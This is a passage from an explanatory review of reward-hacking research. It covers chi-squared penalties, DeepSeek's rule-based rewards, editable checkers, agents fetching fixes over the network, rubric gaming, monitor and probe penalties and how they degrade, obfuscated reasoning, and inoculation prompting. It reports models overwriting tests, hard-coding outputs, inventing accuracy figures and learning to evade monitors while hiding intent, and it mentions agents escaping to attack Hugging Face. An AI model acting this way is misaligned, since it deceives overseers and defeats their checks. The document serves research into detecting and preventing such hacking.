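Their preferred penalty also replaces KL divergence with χ² divergence, which depends on the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of the ratio's logarithm. For the heavy-tailed policy in the first row of the table above, the KL divergence is 0.16 but the χ² divergence is about 100,000. In the second row, the χ² divergence rises to about 10 million while the KL divergence shrinks. A χ² penalty would therefore stop this particular trick, whereas Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty remains vulnerable even when it applies to occupancy.

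Liu and colleagues re-tested this method in 2026 and found that the original code undertrained the separate network that estimates how far the policy's occupancy has moved. Policies therefore still reached situations the reference policy never visited. Training the network for longer made this much less common.

Liu and colleagues also trained the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Across five environments, including simulated traffic control and a small language-model task, their policies had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method's and stayed competitive on the actual true reward. On the language-model task, they also tested an ensemble of reward models, which improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward.

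These results are promising, but the main comparison favors the new method because it uses the same worst-case reward that the method maximizes. The developer also has to guess the correlation, and Liu and colleagues chose values ranging from 0.3 to 0.9. Their worst-case scores leave out runs that reached situations that the reference policy never reaches, where many hacks occur. They separately reported how much time policies spent in those situations.

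## Rewards computed by tests and rules

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program, rather than a learned reward model, computes the reward. For a math problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known answer. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code against a suite of tests. This method is claimed to resist reward hacking because the program has no learned mistakes to exploit, so the model can raise its reward only by solving the problem.

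### DeepSeek's reason for using rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an influential argument for rule-based rewards in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. R1-Zero earned one reward for a correct answer and an equally weighted one for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek left learned reward models out of this training because it had seen policies hack them in large training runs, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power.

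The rules had to provide nearly all the protection against reward hacking. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with a KL penalty of only β = 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to limit how far the model drifted from its starting point. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training problems came from competitions held before 2023, so this gain on newer problems is good evidence that the model learned mathematics.

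For the final R1, DeepSeek used learned reward models to score general qualities such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 steps of training, because longer use could lead to hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. This result is evidence against that reward model, but it is not a fair comparison between learned and rule-based rewards, because the two scored different tasks.

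DeepSeek said that reliable checks are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take so long to run. Most of the failures below come from software tasks, where the model can use tools and edit files.

### Rules and models as checkers

A fairer comparison keeps the task and the training method fixed and changes only the checker. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) did this for mathematics. It first tested three widely used rule-based checkers on a fixed set of answers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But they recognized only 86% of correct answers on average, because the same answer can take different forms, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The checkers missed more correct answers when stronger models wrote them.

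Huang and colleagues then added a second checker, a small language model that rechecked every answer the rules had rejected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and used GPT-4o's judgments as the true score. The policy averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks with the rules alone and 57.3% with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker.

Fine-tuning made the second checker more accurate on the fixed set of answers but worse as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward jumped, and the true score later collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single character such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the fine-tuned checker accepted as correct.

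The researchers also attacked the second checkers directly with 13 kinds of nonsense answer. The table shows how often each checker accepted one of these kinds, empty symbols such as a single bracket.

| Second checker | Accepted empty symbols | Policy gamed it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model, 1.5 billion parameters | 23.6% | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned to check answers | 29.5% | Yes |
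| xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without reasoning first | 0.2% | No |

The ordinary model was almost as easy to fool as the fine-tuned one, but the policy never found the trick. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy was too weak. A stronger one might have found it, so the clean training run is poor evidence that this checker is safe. The xVerify result also shows that a learned checker can resist gaming, at least in one experiment.

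The policy did not game the rules when they were the only checker, which supports DeepSeek's choice. But Huang and colleagues did not test the rules with nonsense answers, and the 99% figure comes from answers that models wrote while trying to solve the problem.

### A puzzle with an editable checker

In mathematics training, the checker normally runs where the model cannot reach it. *Countdown-Code*, from March 2026, tests what happens when the model can edit it. The model must solve an arithmetic puzzle, such as using the numbers 2, 5 and 8 to make 18, where a correct answer is 2 × 5 + 8. It receives two files and can rewrite both. One contains the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and the other contains the code that checks the answer.

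The proxy reward is 1 if the checking code reports success. The true score is 1 only if a separate program, using an exact check, confirms that the expression solves the original puzzle. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward without solving the puzzle, either by changing the target to match whatever it wrote or by making the checking code always report success.

Only two of eight models trained directly on these puzzles learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles even though the loophole was open the whole time.

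The researchers then fine-tuned those six on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers is a common first stage of training. The researchers kept only solutions that passed the tests, as developers usually do. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer, and those solutions passed too. They made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions the researchers kept, or fewer than 200.

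The models still almost never hacked after this fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning quickly increased hacking in some of them. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended with hack rates above 96%. Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning. The model's hack rate then stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles. This control is strong evidence that the few cheating examples caused the hacking in that model. In a separate test with 2,000 examples, more contamination led to earlier hacking, but the lowest contamination level tested was 5%, so the minimum needed to cause hacking is unknown.

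The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, it rose from 3% to 38% of the Qwen2.5-7B solutions that passed the visible tests. The model hard-coded the expected outputs there, although it had learned to cheat in the puzzles by replacing the checker.

A developer who trains an uncontaminated model could therefore conclude that the reward is safe and then see the next model exploit it. Computing the reward with a program does not prevent this, and in this case a program had also let the cheating examples into the training data.

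### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

A model trained only on rule-based rewards can still hack. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as searching server logs or building a data pipeline, with shortcuts of the kind that real test environments often contain. R1-Zero, which was trained only on rule-based rewards, had the highest hack rate, at 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0%. In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the submission checker, found that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

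DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model as R1-Zero, hacked in only 0.6% of cases. The gap appeared in all four groups of tasks and is too large to be chance. The comparison can't show that the rule-based reward caused it, because V3 and R1-Zero differ in all their training after the base model. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on examples of good answers and then used some reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had no such examples and far more emphasis on reinforcement learning. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and Thaman treats the comparison as observational. Isolating the effect of the reward type would require training the same base model on the same problems twice, once with rules and once with a learned reward model.

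Thaman also points out that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hacked more when reinforcement learning on reasoning dominated their training. The comparison between the two Anthropic models is weak evidence because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which hacked more, is also older.

All 13 models hacked more on harder versions of the tasks, which took more work to solve legitimately but had the same shortcuts. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%. The two Claude models that had not hacked on the easier versions reached 1.8% and 1.2%, though increases that small could be due to chance.

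### Closing off the answers

The obvious remedy is to repair the environment. Thaman restricted which files the agents could read, protected the files used for grading, checked each step separately and randomized intermediate results. The average hack rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). The starting rate of 6.5% is higher than the 13 models' average of 4.6% in the main results, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain, but it was clearly large.

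These models were already trained, so they had no opportunity to learn a way around the repairs. A model still in training can learn one, as the Qwen team at Alibaba found with a coding model in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). Its tasks came from real software projects, so the correct fixes were already public. The team removed the links to later versions from each project's files, which is the standard protection, but later in training the agents began to retrieve the fixes over the network.

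The team kept network access because agents need it to install software and read documentation. It added a blocker that rejects commands that try to reach a code repository and tells the agent that the action is prohibited. The team then inspected runs by hand and reported that the hacking had effectively disappeared. Manual inspection is weaker evidence than a measured hack rate. The agents had already found a new route once, and a blocker that recognizes certain commands may miss others.

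Blocking a route during training may also keep the model from learning to use it. The developers of the coding agent in *SWE-Master* (2026) intercepted its attempts to look up fixes throughout training. When they lifted the restriction on the finished model, its score fell slightly, and they concluded that it had never become good at cheating. *CodeLift* (2026) went further, disabling network access altogether and replacing each project's history with a single entry. This removes the known routes but also rules out tasks that need the network.

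How well a repaired test works also depends on the security of the computer system around it, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents showed.

### Tests that fall behind the model

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, June 2026) concludes that no fixed check will keep working. It argues that coding agents are making solutions harder to check than to find, the reverse of the old assumption. Users cannot state everything they want in advance, so any check covers only part of it. As a policy improves, it finds more ways to satisfy the check without doing what the user wanted. The developer repairs the check, the policy improves again, and the repaired check fails too. The team therefore wants developers to keep rebuilding their checks throughout training.

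Rewards can come from tests, language models acting as judges, or human experts. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what a user wants. Language models can assess more of it but are easier to exploit. Human experts are reliable but cannot review as many answers as training produces.

The best evidence comes from a coding model. Before training it, the team removed later versions from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. A monitor then checked the model's runs on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, for signs of cheating. The model passed the tests without being flagged in 36% of runs and passed with signs of cheating in another 41%. During training, its total pass rate could keep rising while its honest pass rate fell. When the team penalized flagged runs during training,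 passes with signs of cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, averaged over three benchmarks. But the same monitor determined both the penalties and the counts, so neither figure includes hacks it missed.

In an earlier analysis, runs in which the agent tampered with the grading code passed only 41% of the time, compared with 60% of all runs, which suggests that the repairs against tampering had worked. Runs in which it retrieved a copy of the solution passed 72% of the time, so that shortcut still seemed to help. These are only correlations, since agents may try different shortcuts on different problems.

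The team's theoretical argument is less convincing. The team claims that continued optimization toward an imperfect goal inevitably leads to reward hacking, and cites Skalse and colleagues, whose theorem does not show that training will lead to a hack. The team also cites Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way. But a developer has to check only the programs a model submits, and can reject any that are too hard to check.

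### Rubrics

Developers have also tried to extend rule-like rewards to tasks without a single correct answer. They write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question, and a language model called the verifier checks whether an answer meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug and its dose, 3 for mentioning side effects and 2 for saying when to see a doctor. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.7. If the verifier awards the 5 points for the drug alone, including the dose does not increase the reward.

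Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong verifier. Three frontier models from different companies acted as reference judges. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly counted as met by the verifier that all three judges rejected.

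| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier kept improving. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but they were of the same kinds, most often accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

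However, a better verifier cannot repair a bad rubric. Even when a model was trained with a strong verifier, language-model judges that used the rubric preferred its answers, while those that saw no rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including content, so the trained model included more. The judges may have biases of their own, but a rubric that omits accuracy would cause the same problem even with a perfect verifier.

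The hacks are also harder to recognize than an overwritten test file. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding as typical. The Qwen team saw padding in web design, where a judge that looked at screenshots and source code led the policy to write ever longer code. Training with a judge that clicked through the page in a live browser led to higher test scores without the extra length. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each training step on a random part of the rubric so that the policy cannot rely on a fixed template, but neither this nor the live-browser judge adds criteria that the rubric's author forgot.

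### The claim that still stands

A narrow version of DeepSeek's claim still holds. If a program compares a short final answer with a known correct one, and the policy can neither alter the program nor look up the answer, the policy can gain little reward except by finding the right answer. The mathematics results for R1-Zero and for the rule-based training by Huang and colleagues support this. The Qwen team's argument is also weakest in this setting, because the program can reject a wrong number just as easily when a stronger model writes it.

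When rules compute the reward, a claim that the training method resists reward hacking covers only the final answer. A policy can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning and still earn the full reward, and the rules will still reject some correct answers. For code, the claim is weaker even when the policy cannot see or edit the tests, because a program can pass every test and fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

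The next test could be a direct attack on the rules, which would take little compute because it requires no model training. The code of the common mathematics checkers is public, so an attacker could run millions of wrong answers through them and look for any they accept.

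## Penalties from monitors during training

A developer who cannot find every loophole can still try to discourage hacking by deducting reward from answers that a monitor flags. Wong and colleagues tested this several times between December 2025 and November 2026, and their conclusions became much more cautious.

### The first result

In December 2025, Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium- and high-difficulty programming problems. A loophole let the model replace the tests that graded it, though nothing in the prompt suggested doing so. They trained each version for 200 steps with three seeds. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. With no intervention, the model found the loophole in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and the final hack rate was about 79%. The baseline trained without the loophole stayed near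 0%.

The most successful realistic monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. Each flag subtracted 3 points from the policy's reward, the full value of a correct answer. None of the three runs learned to hack, and each produced at most three hacks in 51,200 answers. The probe classified only 80% of answers correctly during training, but a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy did worse, and one of its three runs hacked. The researchers suggested that the probe might be detecting early signs of a hack.

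*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 conference paper, reported that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

### The same idea with ten seeds

The November 2026 paper added two environments to the coding one. One is the medical environment mentioned earlier, where a model can earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the other, the model writes short biographies and can raise its score by inventing facts. Training lasted 400 steps in the coding and medical environments and 200 in the biography environment.

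In the coding environment, most runs now hacked despite the penalty, whether it came from a probe or a language-model judge. The policies trained against the judge ended up only slightly better at coding than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe ended up slightly worse.

More than the number of runs had changed, however.

| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 3 | 10 |
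| Training steps (coding) | 200 | 400 |
| Type of probe | Logistic regression | Small neural network with an attention layer |
| Layer the probe read | 34 | 22 |
| Probe's training data | Hacks by earlier policies on similar coding problems | Deception and sycophancy in unrelated tasks |
| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5, told about this kind of loophole | Qwen3 235B, given a general description of reward hacking |

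The probe most likely failed because of its training data. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe of the new type on hacks from three unprotected runs in the same environment. When used as a penalty, this probe suppressed hacking in reruns of those three seeds and in runs with seven new ones. The new design and the longer training therefore do not make a probe fail by themselves. Policies trained against the failed probe were also already hacking within the first 200 steps.

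This comparison is confounded because, according to the paper's appendix, the runs with the specialized probe used an easier set of problems, and easier problems reduce hacking on their own. Some of those problems also overlapped with the probe's training data. No experiment changed only the data. The December result was also weak evidence, since three runs in a row without hacking would happen one time in eight even if hacking occurred in half of all runs.

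If the data does explain the difference, the December result supports a much narrower claim than it seemed to. A developer needs examples of a hack to train such a probe, and with those examples could often close the loophole instead. The November probe is a fairer test of protection against unknown loopholes. Before training, it caught only 51% of the hacks in a test set and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other answers.

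### Random and systematic errors

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which explains why. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, and systematic if its probability also depends on something else about the problem or the answer, such as the answer's format. A policy can learn to produce whatever triggers a systematic error, but it can't make a random error more likely.

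If a monitor catches 90% of hacks and its misses are random, every kind of hack has a 10% chance of going undetected. But if it always misses one particular kind, training reinforces that kind until it makes up nearly all the hacks, and the monitor then catches almost none.

To compare the two cases, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by taking the correct labels and flipping some at random. The artificial monitors with 90% or 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The December probe had outperformed a monitor with random errors, but that probe was trained on examples of the same hack it was used to detect.

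A calculation from the paper shows why a monitor with 10% random errors can work. An answer earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and a flag costs 3 points. A successful hack always passes, and the monitor flags it 90% of the time, so it earns on average

0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

Around the time hacking usually breaks out, honest attempts solve about 35% of the problems. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of all honest attempts, including the unsuccessful ones, an honest attempt earns

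0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work therefore earns more reward, though the margin depends on how hard the problems are. At a solve rate of 20%, where Qwen3-4B started on these problems, an honest attempt also earns 0.8, so the advantage disappears.

The table extends this arithmetic to other monitors, using the real ones' error rates before training and the same 35% solve rate.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
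|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| November probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe missed so many hacks that hacking had the higher expected reward from the start, so it could have failed even if its errors had been random. The judge's result is better evidence that systematic errors matter. At the judge's initial error rates, hacks and honest attempts had about the same expected reward, while the 70% monitor's error rates clearly favor hacking. Yet the 70% monitor did at least as well in training. The most likely explanation is that the judge got worse as the policy changed. These expected rewards are only a rough guide, because GRPO compares answers within small groups instead of using long-run averages.

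Egashira and colleagues isolated the effect by planting errors in a program that checked arithmetic. A checker that accepts a wrong answer rewards bad work, as does a monitor that misses a hack. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Systematically rejecting correct answers in one format also only slowed learning, because the policy switched to another format, but systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage.

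In two of these experiments, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the final scores in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. With a correct checker, the model solved 85.6% of the problems. Its score plateaued at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". The model could open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic correctly, but "python" led it to write code with an invented result, so it lost the ability to do the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, and that a collapse can begin even when the checker accepts very few wrong answers.

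Even random errors can harm some models, so showing that one model tolerates an inaccurate monitor doesn't show that another will. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

### How monitors lose accuracy

In the coding environment, the probe came to miss more of the policies' hacks in two stages. The policies first produced more of the kinds of hacks that the probe had missed from the beginning. Once hacking was common, their internal activity also shifted, so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. The penalty may not be the only cause of this shift, since models that learn to hack without a probe in training show a smaller shift.

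A developer who checks a policy with a different judge after training could still miss many of the hacks that fooled the judge used in training. In the first three runs against the Qwen judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three judges from other developers, which had played no part in the training, became 30% to 34% less accurate on the same runs. More capable judges held up better during training, even though all four judges had similar accuracy beforehand. Policies trained against the strongest judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for policies trained against the Qwen judge. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict helped one and hurt another.

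A monitor can also deteriorate when no hacking occurs. In one run, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of the early answers, all wrongly. The policy never learned to hack, but its internal activity shifted until the flags almost stopped. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on a fixed set of known hacks and found that the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%. A developer who relied on the hack rate would miss this decline and continue training with the weakened monitor.

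### Penalties and screening

Developers can also drop flagged answers from the update, which researchers call screening. Suppose a policy writes four answers to a problem: two honest failures with a reward of 0.5 each, and an honest success and a hack with a reward of 3.5 each. The table shows the GRPO advantages if the monitor flags only the hack.

| | Each honest failure | Honest success | Hack |
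|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Penalty of 3 points | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Screening | −0.71 | +1.41 | Not used |

A penalty makes the hack less likely. Screening removes flagged answers from the update, so the hack isn't reinforced, but it isn't discouraged either. Gradient routing keeps the flagged answers in the update.

In November, four of ten runs hacked even though the researchers had used perfect labels to remove every hack from the updates. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned the full reward, so the policy kept learning to replace tests. A developer who screens out hacks therefore also needs to screen out attempts and near misses.

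Screening also leaves less data in each update. In one December run, the monitor eventually flagged more than half of the answers, and the few hacks it missed then had a large influence on the policy. In the December experiments, more runs hacked with screening than with penalties, but screening hurt coding performance slightly less.

Screening has the advantage of giving the policy less information about the monitor. In the November coding runs, screening with a probe completely prevented the shift in internal activity, but in some of these runs the policy still hacked by using the probe's original blind spots. Screening with a judge did not help.

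Setting the penalty involves a similar tradeoff. Light or rare penalties did not stop hacking at all, while heavy ones made avoiding the monitor more important than solving the problem. In the most extreme setting, every answer lost points in proportion to its probe score, up to twice the value of a correct solution. In 40% of those runs, the policy ended up writing only wrong answers that the probe scored as harmless.

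### What the improved monitors achieved

Wong and colleagues used these findings to redesign the monitors for the medical and biography environments. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, chose a stronger judge, and used probes for screening instead of penalties.

The experiments included easier problems because a policy that can often succeed honestly has less to gain from hacking. Without any monitor, the policy hacked in all the coding runs on the hard problems but in only 60% of those on the easiest set. Doubling training on the easiest set to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking.

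In the medical environment, the improved designs reduced the hack rate to that of the loophole-free baseline, a drop of about 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, with little or no loss in performance. But the probe needed a very low threshold. At that threshold, it flagged 75% of the hacks in a test set and also 48% of the other answers. The researchers chose the threshold using examples of the hack, which a developer facing an unknown loophole would not have.

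For biographies, the improved judge cut the hack rate by 86 points, to zero, whereas the original judge had not reduced it. The improved probe cut it by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of the invented facts in its test data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training.

Even the successful judge kept only about a third of the honest improvement in accuracy, by the measure of usefulness defined earlier. The source material supported 23% of factual claims before training, 49% for the loophole-free baseline and 32% with the judge. The judge may not have caused all of this loss, because the environment with the loophole also gave twice as much weight to detail.

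In the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wong and colleagues wrote that better designs reduced hacking "from 70-100% to 0%". In the later version, from November, they claim a reduction to the level before training "in some interventions". They also state that no method fully prevented hacking without hurting performance, although the improved judge in the medical environment came close. Developers should rely on the narrower claim, though the evidence for it still comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and loopholes that the researchers planted.

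### Penalizing visible reasoning

In these experiments, Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning first. Many stronger models write out their reasoning, and a monitor that reads it can sometimes detect plans to hack. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested training that also penalized such plans. With enough training, the policy still hacked, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intent. They advised developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

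Both groups found that a policy can learn to avoid the monitor's penalty while still hacking. The damage is greater when the penalty applies to reasoning, because the developer loses evidence that would otherwise have remained useful. Wong and colleagues cite later work suggesting that penalties based only on a model's final output can also make its reasoning less revealing, so avoiding direct penalties on reasoning may not be enough to protect it.

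### Adjusting the learning signal

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) propose a method that needs no examples of the hack. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, with one sentence favoring a shortcut and the other favoring doing the job properly. For example, a support worker can close tickets without fixing anything or solve the customers' problems. They averaged the difference in a model's internal activity over 60 such pairs to get a "shortcut direction". The method then measures how strongly the model's activity for each answer points in that direction.

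An answer that scores above the average for its group has its reward multiplied by

1 − α · σ(z)

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average, σ is a function that rises from 0.5 towards 1 as z grows, and α sets the strength. Wu and Tang call the method Advantage Modification, because the changed reward alters the advantages that GRPO computes.

They describe the change as a discount, but at their chosen strength of α = 2 it is a penalty, because any above-average score turns a positive reward negative. For an answer that scores one standard deviation above the average, σ is 0.73 and the multiplier is −0.46, so a reward of 3.5 becomes −1.6. With α = 1 the multiplier never drops below zero, and the hack rate of one model, Phi-4-mini, was 84.0%, compared with 24.9% at α = 2.

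Wu and Tang trained four small models for 200 steps on programming problems with a similar loophole. On two of the models, they compared the method with a penalty from a Claude 4.5 Haiku judge.

| Model | No intervention | Judge penalty | Advantage Modification | Loophole-free baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 24.9% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 15.1% | 1.9% |
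| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | not tested | 18.1% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | not tested | 16.0% | not reported |

These hack rates are much lower than without the method, but they are still above baseline, by 22 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and 13 for Llama. The method also preserved most of the coding ability. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the test problems honestly, compared with 15.2% for the baseline and 1.2% with no intervention.

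The experiments do not show whether a policy can learn to lower its shortcut score while still hacking. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during ordinary training or training with the loophole, but neither model was trained against the score. The November probe lost accuracy under that kind of training.

A short test can also mislead. In their unprotected runs, the models tried to hack in the first 10 steps and mostly failed, returned to honest work until about step 25, and then hacked successfully for the rest of training. A tester who stopped at step 20 would have concluded that the models had given up hacking.

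An independent test would need the method's code as well as the paper. According to the paper, the score is computed from the model's activity at the last word of the prompt. That activity is the same for every answer to a given problem, so the score could not distinguish a hack from an honest attempt. The code presumably reads the activity somewhere in the answer instead. After confirming where, a tester could train a policy against the score for several hundred more steps, then check whether the score still separates a fixed set of hacks from honest answers.

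## Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds a line to each training prompt saying that hacking is allowed or wanted. Hacks still earn reward, whereas a penalty is meant to prevent that. The developer removes the line after training and hopes that the model will then do the task properly.

Two groups introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on programming answers that hard-coded the expected outputs, and added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case." Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before several kinds of bad examples. Both groups used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed answers instead of being rewarded for its own.

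People often merge three claims about the method, although each needs its own evidence:

- The trained model hacks less once the prompt is gone.
- Learning to hack no longer makes the model misbehave in other ways.
- No misbehavior remains under other prompts.

### Why it might work

The usual explanation is that the model learns to associate hacking with the prompt rather than with its own character. A model that hacks when told to is following instructions, so training on those hacks need not change how it behaves when nobody asks for one.

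Wichers and colleagues sketch this as a formula. After training with an inoculation prompt, the model's hack rate without the prompt should be about

h₀ + k(H − hₛ)

where h₀ is the starting model's hack rate without the prompt, hₛ is its hack rate with the prompt, and H is the rate that the training teaches. The factor k is the share of any change learned with the prompt that carries over when the prompt is absent. Suppose the starting model never hacks unasked, the training data consist entirely of hacks, and k is 1. A prompt that already makes the model hack 90% of the time leaves only 10 points to learn, so the final hack rate is 10%. A feeble prompt that makes it hack 20% of the time leads to a final rate of 80%.

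The formula suggests choosing the prompt that brings out the most hacking before training. In four settings, prompts that brought out the bad behavior more strongly also tended to inoculate against it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Across 32 measurements of writing style, k was also close to 1.

Tan and colleagues found that the meaning of the prompt matters. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code without telling the user. Prompts that described malice or subtly faulty code prevented wider misbehavior. A similarly worded prompt that mentioned no fault did not, and neither did a meaningless string. In another experiment, they taught a small Qwen model that a character called Alice speaks German, then fine-tuned it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice." The prompt kept German from spreading to another character, but only if the model had learned about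 Alice beforehand.

Other results fit the explanation less well. None of the prompts made the untrained Qwen 2 model hack, so the formula predicts they would have no effect, yet they still inoculated it. When Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against learning a love of owls, a prompt about hating owls worked and one about loving birds did not, so the word "owl" apparently mattered more than the sentiment. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work by Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke that attributes part of the effect to training under any fixed prompt, because a model may tie what it learns to text that was present throughout training. The explanation is therefore partly right, but a developer cannot use it to predict whether a particular prompt will work.

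### Hacking after the prompt is removed

In supervised fine-tuning, inoculation clearly reduces hacking. Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B only on hard-coded answers. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, presumably because even the hard-coded answers taught it to write valid Python and follow instructions. All four prompts did better than training normally and adding a warning against hacking afterwards.

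Africa and Holmes later repeated this test on three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. Without inoculation, the models hard-coded answers to 87–98% of new problems. Adding an inoculation prompt to the bad examples and mixing in clean examples reduced the rate to about 5% for all three models. Some of that drop may come from the clean examples.

An inoculation prompt has to describe the behavior it is meant to prevent. Tan and colleagues used their "malicious, evil assistant" prompt on a set of reward-hacking examples. The trained model still hacked tasks like those in its training data, although it hard-coded much less often on realistic programming problems. The prompt had inoculated the model against malice, but most of the hacks were harmless. Small changes in wording can also matter. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than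 "Respond as if the above solution is correct."

Inoculation prompting is harder to use in reinforcement learning because the prompt also changes which answers the policy writes. A policy told to hack does so sooner and more often, and the update reinforces those hacks. In December 2025, Wong and colleagues tried several inoculation prompts on Qwen3-4B in their environment with replaceable tests. Some runs ended with little hacking after the prompt was removed, while others learned to hack almost completely. The most protective prompt told the model that only passing the tests mattered and described the loophole. It also reduced coding performance the most, and writing it requires knowing the loophole in advance.

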